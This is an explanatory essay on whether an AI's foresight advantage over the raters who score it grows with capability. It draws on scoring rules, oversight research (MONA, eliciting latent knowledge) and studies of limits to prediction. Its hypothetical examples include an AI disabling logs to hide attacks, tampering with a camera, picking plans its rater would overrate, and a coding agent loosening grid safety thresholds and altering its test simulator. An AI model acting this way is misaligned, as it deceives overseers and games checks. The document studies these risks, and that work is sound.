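# Whether an AI's advantage in predicting consequences grows with its capability

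## What is being compared, and how foresight is measured

Developers train many AI systems by having a person or another AI system score what the AI has done or proposes to do, then making high-scoring behaviour more common. The score often depends on effects that have not happened yet. An AI that predicts those effects better than its judge could win approval for actions that the judge would reject with hindsight. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether this advantage in prediction grows as AIs become more capable.

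Suppose an AI that sets prices for an online marketplace proposes raising the commission on small suppliers whenever demand is strong. The rule would bring in more revenue this quarter, but within two years it would drive many of the suppliers to a competitor, and the marketplace would lose more than it gained. A *rater* has to score the proposal today, with a revenue projection for the quarter but only a guess about the suppliers. The rater is the person or system whose judgement developers use to reward, correct or approve an AI's action.

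### Why a rating is a forecast

The best-known way of training on judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model to predict what people would prefer. Finally, they use the reward model to score the language model's responses and adjust the language model towards higher scores. Raters never see most of the scored responses, so the reward model applies their judgement, including their mistakes, to new cases.

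People no longer supply all the scores either. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews methods in which a judge, often another language model, marks a response on each of a written list of criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is the weighted sum of the marks. Scoring still requires foresight, whether the judge is a person or an AI, because a criterion such as "does not damage relations with suppliers" calls for a guess about the next two years.

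If a maths problem has a known answer, developers can check the response immediately and reward correctness without any forecast. The pricing rule can't be checked until the suppliers have stayed or left. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of what people want from an AI is like the pricing rule, because whether advice was helpful depends on what happens after someone acts on it. The paper defines a person's *foresight value* as the utility they expect, given their own prediction of the outcome. A rating given straight after the conversation can reflect only that expectation, and the real utility may be quite different.

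*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a forecast an explicit part of the reward. The AI learns to optimise for its next step only, and part of the reward for that step is an overseer's estimate of how much it improves future prospects. The overseer must not base this estimate on the action's results. To show how far an overseer can fall short, the paper gives the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only afterwards that it was brilliant. A rater scoring the move on the spot would have marked it down, so poor foresight can lead overseers to penalise good actions as well as approve bad ones.

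### Scoring the AI and the rater

The *foresight advantage* is how much more accurately the AI predicts the effects of an action than its rater does on the same questions. An AI has a separate foresight advantage for each kind of question and each *horizon*, meaning how far ahead the prediction is. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), an ongoing test of AI forecasting, uses eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, for many of its questions. An AI might predict much more accurately than its rater whether suppliers will complain next month, but no more accurately whether the marketplace will exist in ten years.

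To put a number on accuracy, forecasters mostly use the *Brier score*: the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over questions. Lower is better. A rater who gives a 0.7 chance that the suppliers leave scores 0.09 if they leave and 0.49 if they stay. A rater who says 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. (For quantities such as revenue there is a relative called CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over all thresholds.)

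One event says little about a forecaster, so what matters is the expected score. Let p be the best probability that anyone could obtain for the event, and f the probability that the forecaster states. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − f)². With probability 1 − p it doesn't, and the score is f². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p − 2pf + f² = p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

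The second term is the forecaster's own error, and it vanishes when f = p. Nobody can do better in expectation than to state the best probability, which also means that the score gives no one a reason to shade a forecast. The first term remains even then. It measures the *irreducible uncertainty*, what is left after someone has used all obtainable information as well as possible, and it sets the *ceiling*, the best score any forecaster could reach on the question. (Since low scores are good, a good ceiling is a low number.)

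| Best obtainable probability p | Ceiling | Rater who says 0.5 | Largest possible advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.25 | 0.2025 |

The more that can be known about an outcome, the larger a forecaster's possible advantage. If the best anyone could say is that the suppliers will leave with probability 0.7, even a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score is only 0.04 better than that of a 50% forecast. If careful study would show that they are 95% likely to leave, the possible advantage is about five times as large.

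When an event has a 50% chance of happening, an AI can't outperform a rater who predicts 0.5, but it can outperform an overconfident one. A rater who predicts 0.9 has an expected Brier score of 0.41, which is 0.16 worse than the best possible expected score of 0.25. An AI can therefore gain a good deal over such a rater just by recognizing that the outcome is unpredictable.

If a is the AI's probability and r is the rater's, the foresight advantage on a question is (p − r)² − (p − a)². The ceiling cancels out, so researchers can measure the advantage without knowing the ceiling. Once the AI states p, further capability can't increase the advantage on that question, which then changes only if the rater's probability changes.

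The cancelling works only when the AI and the rater answer the same questions. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) shows that a perfect forecaster's expected score worsens by 0.07 when the true probability moves from 0.1 to 0.2, while a forecasting error of 0.1 on a fixed question worsens the expected score by only 0.01. An AI given easy questions can therefore score much better than an equally good rater given hard ones. In the paper's simulations, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfect forecaster typically scored 0.167, but over 300 questions the score could range from 0.144 to 0.19 by chance.

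A rater can also be well calibrated and still predict much worse than someone who knows more. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) splits a forecaster's error into miscalibration (events given 70% don't happen 70% of the time) and lost information. In a marketplace version of the paper's example, half of all pricing rules drive suppliers away with probability 0.9, the other half with probability 0.1, and the rater says 0.5 every time. The rater is perfectly calibrated, because half the rules do drive suppliers away, but scores 0.25. Someone who could tell the two kinds of rule apart would score 0.09. Calibration training wouldn't help this rater, who needs to know more about the rules.

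It is harder to settle how much can be predicted at all. Prediction error can be *irreducible* in a narrow sense or a wide one. In *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), irreducible error is what no better algorithm could remove given the task as defined, including which facts the forecaster gets. In the wide sense, it is the error that would remain even with all the information anyone could obtain. The wide sense is the one that matters here, because an AI may have read supplier correspondence that its rater has not. But *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) argues that nobody can tell in practice how close they are to this limit, since new data or methods may always turn up. When an AI and its rater score alike, both may have reached the limit, or both may be missing the same thing. The best achievable accuracy also falls as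 the horizon lengthens (Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote is easier to predict at the next election than three elections on), most sharply in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

A plain forecast predicts an outcome, such as whether share prices will be higher a year from now. The question "Will share prices be higher if a Republican wins the presidential election?" can mean two things. A *conditional forecast* predicts share prices given that one observes a Republican win. A *causal forecast* predicts what difference it would make to put a Republican in office, with everything up to election day the same. Statisticians write the three as P(Y), P(Y | X) and P(Y | do(X)), where "do" means that someone sets X instead of merely seeing it.

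The two readings differ because the economy also affects elections. If voters turn to one party when times are bad, bad times will follow that party's victories even if its policies are harmless. To avoid this problem, Snowberg, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Partisan Impacts on the Economy*, studied Election Day 2004, when flawed exit polls, and then the count, changed traders' minds about who would win for reasons unrelated to the economy. From the price movements that followed, they inferred that traders expected higher share prices, interest rates and oil prices under Bush than under Kerry.

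Even well-informed conditional forecasts can mislead someone who has to choose. In January 2004, prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people trade contracts on election results, implied that the Democrats would get 55.4% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards and 50.1% if they nominated John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* why a delegate who wanted to win couldn't conclude from these prices that the party should pick Edwards. Traders gave him only about a 15% chance of the nomination, and he might get it only if, for example, Southern Democrats became energised or he proved to be a politician of extraordinary ability. Either would also help him in November. The 55.4% was therefore a forecast of the Democrats' vote share if something like this happened, and nominating Edwards without it might not produce the same result.

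A rater who approves or rejects an action needs the causal forecast. Suppose marketplaces mostly raise commissions when they are already in trouble and losing suppliers. Past data will then show suppliers leaving after commissions rise, whether or not the increases caused any of them to leave. An AI that has learned this pattern perfectly may still be wrong about what this rule would do here.

Causal forecasts are also much harder to score, because the marketplace either adopts the rule or doesn't, and we see only the outcome of the choice it made. The blogger dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, recommends making at least some decisions at random. This breaks the link between the choice and its circumstances, but people wouldn't want to choose a president that way. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses a computer strategy game instead. It copies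 a saved game, changes one thing in the copy, lets the computer play on, and scores forecasts against what then happens. Real-world forecasting tests ordinarily can't do this, so a good record on them is only indirect evidence that an AI foresees the effects of actions better than its rater.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

Scoring the AI and an unaided rater separately shows which predicts better. Suppose the suppliers are 95% likely to leave, and the AI forecasts 0.95 while the rater forecasts 0.5. The AI's advantage, measured as the difference in expected Brier scores, is 0.2025.

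An *assisted rater* has seen the AI's forecast or has AI tools for research, forecasting or criticism. The AI may predict much better than an unassisted rater but no better than an assisted one. A rater who adopts the AI's forecast of 0.95 closes the gap, even though the AI's capability hasn't changed. One who moves only halfway, to 0.725, removes three quarters of the gap, because the score squares the error. Assistance can also make the rater's prediction worse. Liang and colleagues stress that this prediction depends in part on what the AI has told the rater. Farquhar and colleagues would allow an AI to explain its action before the overseer scores it, but they warn that this makes it easier for a single bad action to earn a high reward, since the AI still has an incentive to make the rater expect good results. If a persuasive explanation lowers the rater's forecast from 0.5 to 0.2, the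 gap grows to more than 0.56.

We can't tell from the Brier score alone whether the AI, or the training process, can exploit whatever gap remains. The score treats a rater who is too pessimistic the same as one who is too optimistic, but only the optimistic one approves harmful rules. The stakes also matter. Suppose the pricing rule is sure to bring in $1 million and losing the suppliers would cost $1.5 million. A rater who puts the chance of losing them at 0.5 expects a net gain of $250,000 and approves the rule. If the true probability is 0.95, the rule loses $425,000 on average. If it is 0.7, approval is still a mistake, but the average loss is only $50,000. In a simple choice like this one, the expected loss from a wrong approval can't exceed the rater's error in probability times the size of the harm. A small foresight advantage is therefore nearly harmless for a pricing rule, but may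 not be for an action that could do enormous damage.

If developers sample ten pricing rules and reinforce the one with the highest score, they will tend to pick a rule whose harm the rater underestimated. This can happen even if the AI doesn't intend or foresee it.

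## The case that stronger AIs foresee what their raters cannot

Many alignment researchers worry about an AI that foresees harms its rater misses, and they expect this advantage to grow with the AI's capability.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, described an early version of this worry, which he called the *informed oversight problem*. Suppose a company rewards an AI for defending its network, and the rater gives a high score whenever no attack seems to have happened. The AI can earn that score by stopping attacks or by disabling the logs that would reveal them. Even a rater who sees every bit the AI sends may not know which it did, because the bits mean little without the AI's understanding of the network. To reward only real defence, the rater has to know everything the AI knows that bears on whether its action is good. Much of that knowledge comes from patterns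 in a vast number of training examples. Nobody has written these patterns down, and a rater who read the same examples might not notice them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more sweeping argument in a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AGI, meaning AI that can do most kinds of thinking at least as well as people. *AGI Ruin*, MIRI's 2025 revision of the list, discusses foresight in points 28 to 30. It argues that an AI smarter than people in some domain will consider options they haven't thought of, and that they won't see all the consequences of what it proposes (point 28). It adds that people can't tell by inspecting a proposal whether its consequences will be good, because those consequences occur in the real world, much of which nobody understands (point 29). Finally, it argues that people would turn to a powerful AI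 for plans they couldn't make themselves, above all for a "pivotal act" big enough to save the world from other dangerous AIs. Such plans would depend on facts people don't know, so people couldn't work out everything the plans would do from their own knowledge (point 30).

Point 30 gives a reason for the advantage to persist: an AI that knew only what its rater knew would be much less useful. But foreseeing *all* the effects of a plan is a very demanding standard, and the marketplace's rater mainly needs to know whether the suppliers will leave. Yudkowsky also remarks that nobody could be sure of seeing through every plan of an equally intelligent human who was trying to fool them. If so, part of the difficulty comes from deception and would exist even if the AI were no more capable than its rater.

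### Where the extra foresight would come from

An AI can take in more information than its rater. It can read every message that suppliers have sent to the marketplace, while a rater can read a few dozen in an hour. If the messages reveal which pricing rules will drive suppliers away, reading them all gives the AI better forecasts than the rater can make. This advantage is limited, since the ten-thousandth complaint rarely changes a forecast. The AI can also share what it learned fairly easily by showing the rater the three messages that matter. A pattern that the AI absorbed from millions of training examples is harder to share, because there may be no particular message that demonstrates it.

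Longer chains of inference could matter more. A rater can easily see that a higher commission costs suppliers money. To foresee that the marketplace will lose its shoppers, someone has to work out that small suppliers will drop their slow-selling goods, that shoppers who want those goods will go to a competitor, and that the competitor will then attract the remaining suppliers. Suppose the rater gets each step of such a chain right with probability 0.95 and the AI with probability 0.99, and a single mistake makes the conclusion wrong. Over 10 steps the rater reaches the right conclusion 60% of the time and the AI 90%. Over 50 steps the figures are 8% and 61%. A small advantage at each step becomes a large one over many steps, though by 300 steps the AI succeeds only 5% of the time and the gap has mostly closed.

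The AI's plans can also run over many steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a harmful strategy may need several actions, none of which would earn the reward alone, and that an early action can make the rater's later evaluations less reliable. A rater who scores the actions one by one could miss the strategy.

Some effects depend on facts that the rater doesn't know. *Strong uncontainability*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of asking someone from the 10th century how people in the 20th would cool their houses. That person might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They wouldn't expect an air conditioner to work even if they saw its exact blueprint, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity drives a compressor. The article calls an AI strongly uncontainable if it has good strategies that people wouldn't recognise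 as good even when told exactly what they were, unless they also learned the background facts.

In the air conditioner example, the rater would reject a good plan out of ignorance. The same ignorance could lead the rater to approve a bad plan, such as a machine whose coolant was poisonous in a way that 10th-century medicine couldn't detect. The rater in this example could also be taught, since a patient engineer could explain compressors.

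How often AIs will have such strategies depends on the domain. The article's main reasons to expect them are that some domains, especially human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and that earlier generations wrongly thought they knew the basic laws of nature. But people understand some domains very well. They know enough chemistry, for example, to rule out turning lead into gold with ordinary reagents, however clever the chemist. MIRI likewise contrasts tic-tac-toe, where a superintelligence might have no way to beat a person, with the human mind, where a person might see the AI's whole strategy and still not understand why it worked.

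An AI can also search through options that its rater never considered. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* starts with the chess computer Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict its every move could play at least as well by making those moves. But the article notes that an AI that is less capable than people overall may still surprise them by searching a part of the space of options that they handle badly.

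The chess example is a weaker argument about raters than it looks, because a rater normally has to predict only what a proposed plan will do, not which plan the AI will propose. Yudkowsky's point 28 combines the two tasks. Unfamiliar options matter for a rater's foresight mainly because experience with familiar ones may be a poor guide to their effects, but also because the rater's mistakes are more likely to decide the outcome when the AI searches more options.

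### Why wider search makes the same errors more costly

Suppose an AI generates n plans of equal true value, and the rater's estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation s. The top-rated plan is then the one with the largest error, so it tends to turn out worse than estimated. Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. James Smith and Robert Winkler introduced the term in 2006 with an example that the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes. With three options and a standard deviation of 1, the estimate for the chosen option is on average 0.85 too high, even though each estimate is unbiased before anyone chooses.

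For larger searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected largest of n standard normal draws as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, for n from 2 to 100 million. Multiplying this by s gives the middle column below. The last column is the chance that at least one plan has an error above 2.5s.

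| Plans searched | Average overrating of the top-rated plan | Chance of an error above 2.5s |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54s | 6% |
| 100 | 2.50s | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.24s | 99.8% |

Suppose that every plan would lose the marketplace $250,000, that the rater's errors have a standard deviation of $100,000, and that the rater approves the top-rated plan if it looks profitable. A plan is then approved only if the rater overrates it by more than $250,000. This happens about one time in 17 when the AI searches ten plans, and almost always when it searches a thousand. Neither the rater's accuracy nor the AI's has changed, so a fixed advantage in foresight can do far more damage as the AI searches more plans.

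The growth slows, however. Going from 10 plans to 100 adds nearly 1s to the average overrating, going from 100 to 1,000 adds 0.74s, and a million plans bring the total to only about 4.9s. Better rating can therefore make up for a great deal of search. Halving the rater's errors would cut the overrating among 1,000 plans to 1.62s, almost as low as it was among 10.

The assumption of equal true values also makes the problem look worse than it usually is. In Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Suppose the plans' true values are also normally distributed, with the same spread s as the errors. The top-rated of 1,000 plans is then overrated by about 2.3s on average, but its true value is also about 2.3s above that of the average plan, so the wider search still finds a better plan.

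The overrating also depends on how independent the rater's errors are from plan to plan. A thousand small variations on one pricing rule will share most of the rater's errors, so searching through them is more like searching through a handful of distinct rules. But the overrating may grow faster with search than the table shows if raters misjudge plans by enormous amounts more often than a normal distribution predicts.

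Selecting for approval produces all this without foresight, so overrated plans in training are not enough to show that the AI foresees more than its rater.

Foresight lets an AI find plans its raters would overrate before it gets any feedback. A blind search has to submit every plan to the rater, or to a reward model that imitates the rater. An AI that can predict the ratings can search internally and propose only the plan it expects to score highest. If it considers 1,000 plans, the rater sees one attractive plan and none of the 999 rejects, some of which might have aroused suspicion. This matters most for actions that happen only once, where nobody can learn from a bad first try. In point 20 of its list, MIRI argues that human raters' errors are regular and predictable, so a system that learns to predict their ratings will learn their errors too. Such an AI could deliberately look for an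 overrated plan instead of finding one by chance.

To win approval, an AI mainly has to predict the rater. It has to predict the world only as far as the rater will see it. More foresight does harm when the AI pursues the rating itself, or another goal that conflicts with the rater's. An AI successfully trained to avoid bad effects could instead use its foresight to reject plans that the rater would overrate.

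*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) presents a formal model of a designer who cares about outcomes but can convey those preferences only approximately. The AI knows how its environment works and chooses whatever scores best on the approximation. To isolate the role of this knowledge, the paper compares the AI with one that acts with no knowledge of its environment or the designer's wishes. A robot with a randomly initialised controller falls over, whereas a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly initialised objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper gives conditions under which simple or random behaviour is safe, but a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed objective causes catastrophe unless the designer has conveyed a prohibitive amount of information about what they want.

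One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and for writing code that passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so the tests still pass. An agent acting at random would struggle even to get a code change accepted. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

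The paper's result supports the view that a given flaw in an AI's reward is more dangerous when the AI knows more. It is weaker evidence about raters, because the reward in the model scores outcomes directly and never changes, so nobody has to forecast anything and no rater learns or gets help. The paper also proves that limiting the AI's capability by the right amount would both avert catastrophe and yield valuable outcomes, so within the model, danger doesn't rise with every increase in competence from zero.

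### Whether the rater can borrow the foresight

If an AI knows that the suppliers will leave, the rater could ask it. The best-known analysis of why this might fail is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. An AI operates the machinery. Its predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. People judge these predicted videos, a model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted videos people would like.

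Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a robber has taken the real one. People would approve because the video looks fine, even though they see more than the marketplace's rater, who gets no video of the future. Yet to predict the video correctly, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account, so it contains the information that would change people's minds.

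ARC's first idea is to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the model that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's internal workings. Developers train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer honestly in situations that they can't follow. The report describes two reporters that this training could produce:

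- A *direct translator* works out what the predictor has inferred about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

The translator, which reports what the AI knows, and the simulator, which predicts what a human would say, both answer every training question correctly, so the training data give no reason to prefer the translator. If the human labels contain some mistakes, the simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them. On a plan that would fool people, the simulator gives the answer a fooled person would give, so the rater learns nothing by asking the AI. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

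Christiano and colleagues show that good answers on questions people can check don't guarantee good answers on questions they can't, but this doesn't prove that borrowing fails. They look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible counterexample. They find it plausible at first sight that training on easy questions would produce an honest reporter, since translating what the predictor already knows may be the most natural way to answer.

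A rater could instead refuse to approve anything they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues come close to recommending this for future AIs. Other researchers try to use better oversight to widen the range of strategies that human experts can understand. Farquhar and colleagues expect AIs eventually to outstrip people's ability to anticipate their plans, and would limit an AI's long-term planning to strategies that experts can understand. The AI then also won't learn excellent strategies that people can't understand. Because the risks from present systems are limited, Farquhar and colleagues don't advise training today's AIs this way. Christiano and colleagues fear that if choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted results works very well, someone will build AIs that do it despite the danger.

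Refusing is also hard to define in practice, because every action has some consequences that the rater understands and others that they don't. People often approve an action because similar ones turned out well, without knowing why they did. A rater who does this can again reward an AI that knows why the action won't work this time, or why the earlier ones only seemed to work.

The advantage keeps growing with capability only if two conditions hold. First, there must be consequential questions that people forecast far less accurately than is possible, and more capable AIs must keep getting closer to that limit. If a careful person can already predict almost as well as possible, the AI soon runs out of room to improve. Second, the rater must be unable to gain the AI's foresight by asking it, checking its reasoning or using other AIs. If the rater can learn most of what the AI knows in these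 ways, the gap between them may stay small even as the AI improves for years.

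## The case that unpredictability limits everyone

If the long-run effects of most actions are unpredictable, even a very capable AI will foresee them no better than its rater does.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman make a version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They expect AIs to surpass people in software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that AIs will process information far better than people do. But they doubt that this would make an AI much better at long-term strategy, because they think skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one plans.

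At short horizons, a sophisticated forecaster beats a simple one by a wide margin. Everyone's errors grow as the horizon lengthens, until even the best forecaster does no better than a simple rule such as "things will go as they usually do". Following that rule takes only modest skill, so greater capability gives no advantage beyond that horizon. Barak and Edelman see this pattern in forecasts of the weather and the economy. They expect the same for companies and countries, where many people, each hard to predict, affect one another.

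They also cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock, known for his work on *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts have been far more accurate than those of ordinary participants. He advises aspiring superforecasters to skip "clocklike" questions, where a rule of thumb gets close to the right answer, and "cloud-like" ones, where even elaborate statistics do no better than chance. Effort improves forecasts most in the "Goldilocks zone" between them.

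If this is right, an AI's foresight advantage should first grow and then shrink as the horizon lengthens. Both the AI and the rater can see that a higher commission will bring in more money tomorrow. The AI may know much more than the rater about whether suppliers will leave within two years. But to predict whether the marketplace will exist in thirty years, both may have to rely on how often such companies last that long. A more capable AI could increase its advantage at middle horizons and extend it to longer ones. But where nobody can predict better than that base rate, the AI could have an advantage only over a rater who was overconfident enough to ignore it.

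Barak and Edelman draw evidence from Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. They argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a large company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average. In a reply, Paul Christiano called this the essay's weakest point. Chief executives also need experience and many weakly correlated abilities, and companies don't choose them perfectly, so their average test score would be moderate even if ability mattered a great deal. Differences among Swedish men are also a poor guide to a forecaster far outside the human range.

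### How much further a better measurement can see

Barak and Edelman's curve is only illustrative, but researchers can calculate where forecasts fail for some physical systems. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that some abilities have provable limits. The essay introduces a series from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. They point out that a superintelligence could have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, like tic-tac-toe, or because it is too hard for anyone to do well, like predicting a chaotic system far ahead.

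Suppose a forecaster's initial error is d, and errors grow exponentially at rate L. After a time T, the error is d·e^(LT). The forecast stays useful until the error reaches D, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting d·e^(LT) equal to D and taking logarithms gives the horizon:

T = ln(D/d) / L

How far ahead a forecaster can predict depends on the initial error only through its logarithm, so halving the error adds the same small amount of time whether the original measurement was crude or precise.

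Heninger (2023) works this out for a simplified game of pinball. Three discs with a radius of 2 cm stand in a triangle, 5 cm apart, on a flat board without friction, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart strike a disc at slightly different points, where its surface faces in slightly different directions. These directions differ by an angle of at least d divided by the disc's radius, and the bounce doubles that difference. When the balls reach the next disc, 5 cm away, they are at least 5 × 2d/2 = 5d apart. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five, which makes L equal to ln 5, or about 1.61 per bounce.

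An error of 2.4 cm is larger than a disc's radius, so a ball that should have hit the middle of a disc could miss it completely. With this as the tolerated error, the formula gives:

| Initial error in the ball's position | Bounces until the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2.0 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.3 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.6 |
| 0.1 nanometre (about an atom's width) | 12.0 |

Each thousandfold gain in precision makes about four more bounces predictable. Extra precision stops helping at about the width of an atom, because measuring the ball's position more precisely than that would make its velocity less certain. Heninger concludes that nobody can predict the ball for more than 12 bounces, however intelligent they are and however good their equipment.

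By the same formula, if the rater's initial error is r and the AI's is a, the AI can predict further ahead by ln(r/a)/L, whatever error they both tolerate. A rater who measures to a millimetre can predict two bounces, and an AI that measures to a micrometre can predict six. The AI therefore has an advantage from the third bounce to the sixth, but chaos prevents either of them from predicting the seventh or any later bounce.

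How much this matters outside pinball depends on how fast errors grow. If errors double once a year, the same thousandfold gain in precision extends accurate prediction by ten years, which would cover most of what a rater cares about in a pricing rule. Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in marketplaces, and the rate may not be constant.

The pinball example also leaves out an important source of foresight, which is a better understanding of a system's rules. Pinball's rules are simple geometry, and Heninger stresses that more cognitive effort wouldn't help a player who already knows them. People know the rules that govern suppliers' decisions much less well, so an AI could gain an advantage over its rater by understanding them better, even with identical measurements. Heninger and Johnson accept that limits on prediction are much harder to prove for the messy systems people care about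 most.

### How well anyone can predict people

Researchers can't derive a limit on how well anyone can predict politics, as they can for pinball, but they can guess where it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI wouldn't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. If AIs keep improving, their prediction can stay true only if trained teams are already close to the limit.

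Narayanan had earlier co-written one of the best-known studies of how predictable people's lives are. That study, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), describes the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition that used data on 4,242 families who had a child in a large US city around 2000. The organisers gave competitors 12,942 variables about each family, collected between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also gave six outcomes from when the child was 15: the child's school grades and grit, the household's material hardship, whether the household had been evicted, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The competitors had to predict the same outcomes for other families.

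The organisers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of them using machine learning, and scored them by R². On this scale, 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. For each outcome, the teams' forecasts were closer to one another than the best forecast was to the truth, so combining them helped little.

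For a yes-or-no outcome such as eviction, R² is the fraction by which a forecaster's Brier score is lower than that of someone who gives every family the average probability. If one family in five is evicted, that person scores 0.16, and a forecaster with an R² of 0.05 scores 0.152. An AI that could do no better would have a foresight advantage of only 0.008 over a rater who knew the average.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families to find out why the forecasts were so poor (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades were much better or worse than the best algorithm had predicted. Some had experienced events after the data ended. Bella's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Charles, who attended an online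 school, spent one term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, while the prediction was 3.15.

In other cases the survey had missed something that already existed. Lola averaged 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning when her mother was in trouble. Hennessey averaged 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71. On the survey she had said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest possible answer, but in the interview she described physical fights and her mother calling the police.

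Lundberg and colleagues count all of these as irreducible error in the narrow sense, which takes the survey answers as given. But someone who had talked to Lola's neighbour, or seen Hennessey at home, would have known things the survey didn't record. An AI could therefore have a foresight advantage if it had access to such facts and its rater didn't. It would need very broad access, because what mattered differed from child to child, and the interviews revealed no short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the forecasts.

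The algorithms also had too few examples to learn from, since they trained on the grades of only 2,121 children. Even if an expert cut the variables to 1,000, a model that let every pair interact would have 500,500 parameters to estimate. An AI that already understood a good deal about families might need fewer examples, but Lundberg and colleagues see no evidence that human experts have the necessary knowledge, and they aren't sure that anyone ever will. They expect low accuracy to be normal for forecasts of people's lives from long-running surveys, except over very short periods, such as a day, or when a person's past result is a good guide to the next one.

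Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, collected 852 million tweets containing links, posted by 51 million users in February 2015. They trained models on the first three weeks and predicted how often people would retweet posts from the last week. The best model reached an R² of 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts for which every variable was available. A model using only how often, on average, people had retweeted the user's earlier posts did almost as well. Models using only information about the content had an R² of less than 0.05.

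Martin and colleagues simulated the spread of posts through an artificial network of 7 million users to see how much of the remaining error came from chance. They could start the same post from the same user a thousand times and see how much the results varied. Perfect knowledge of the starting conditions gave an R² of about 0.93 when all posts were equally infectious, but only 0.60 when infectiousness varied by 15% from post to post, probably because the more infectious posts spread more erratically.

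The simulations also tested forecasters who could only estimate how infectious a post was. In one setting, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 as the typical error in this estimate rose from 20% to 30%. Martin and colleagues take this as a reason to expect low accuracy in practice, since nobody knows the quality of a post exactly. But the result also implies that an AI whose estimate is off by 20% would predict much better than a rater whose estimate is off by 30%, even though the AI knows only modestly more.

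All three studies show that large datasets and good statistical methods can leave most of an outcome unexplained. They are weaker evidence that nobody could predict better. The Twitter models, for example, had data on a post's topic and source but couldn't interpret the post as a person or a language model would. Yan and Rahal's warning that nobody can tell how close a forecast is to the limit of predictability applies here too.

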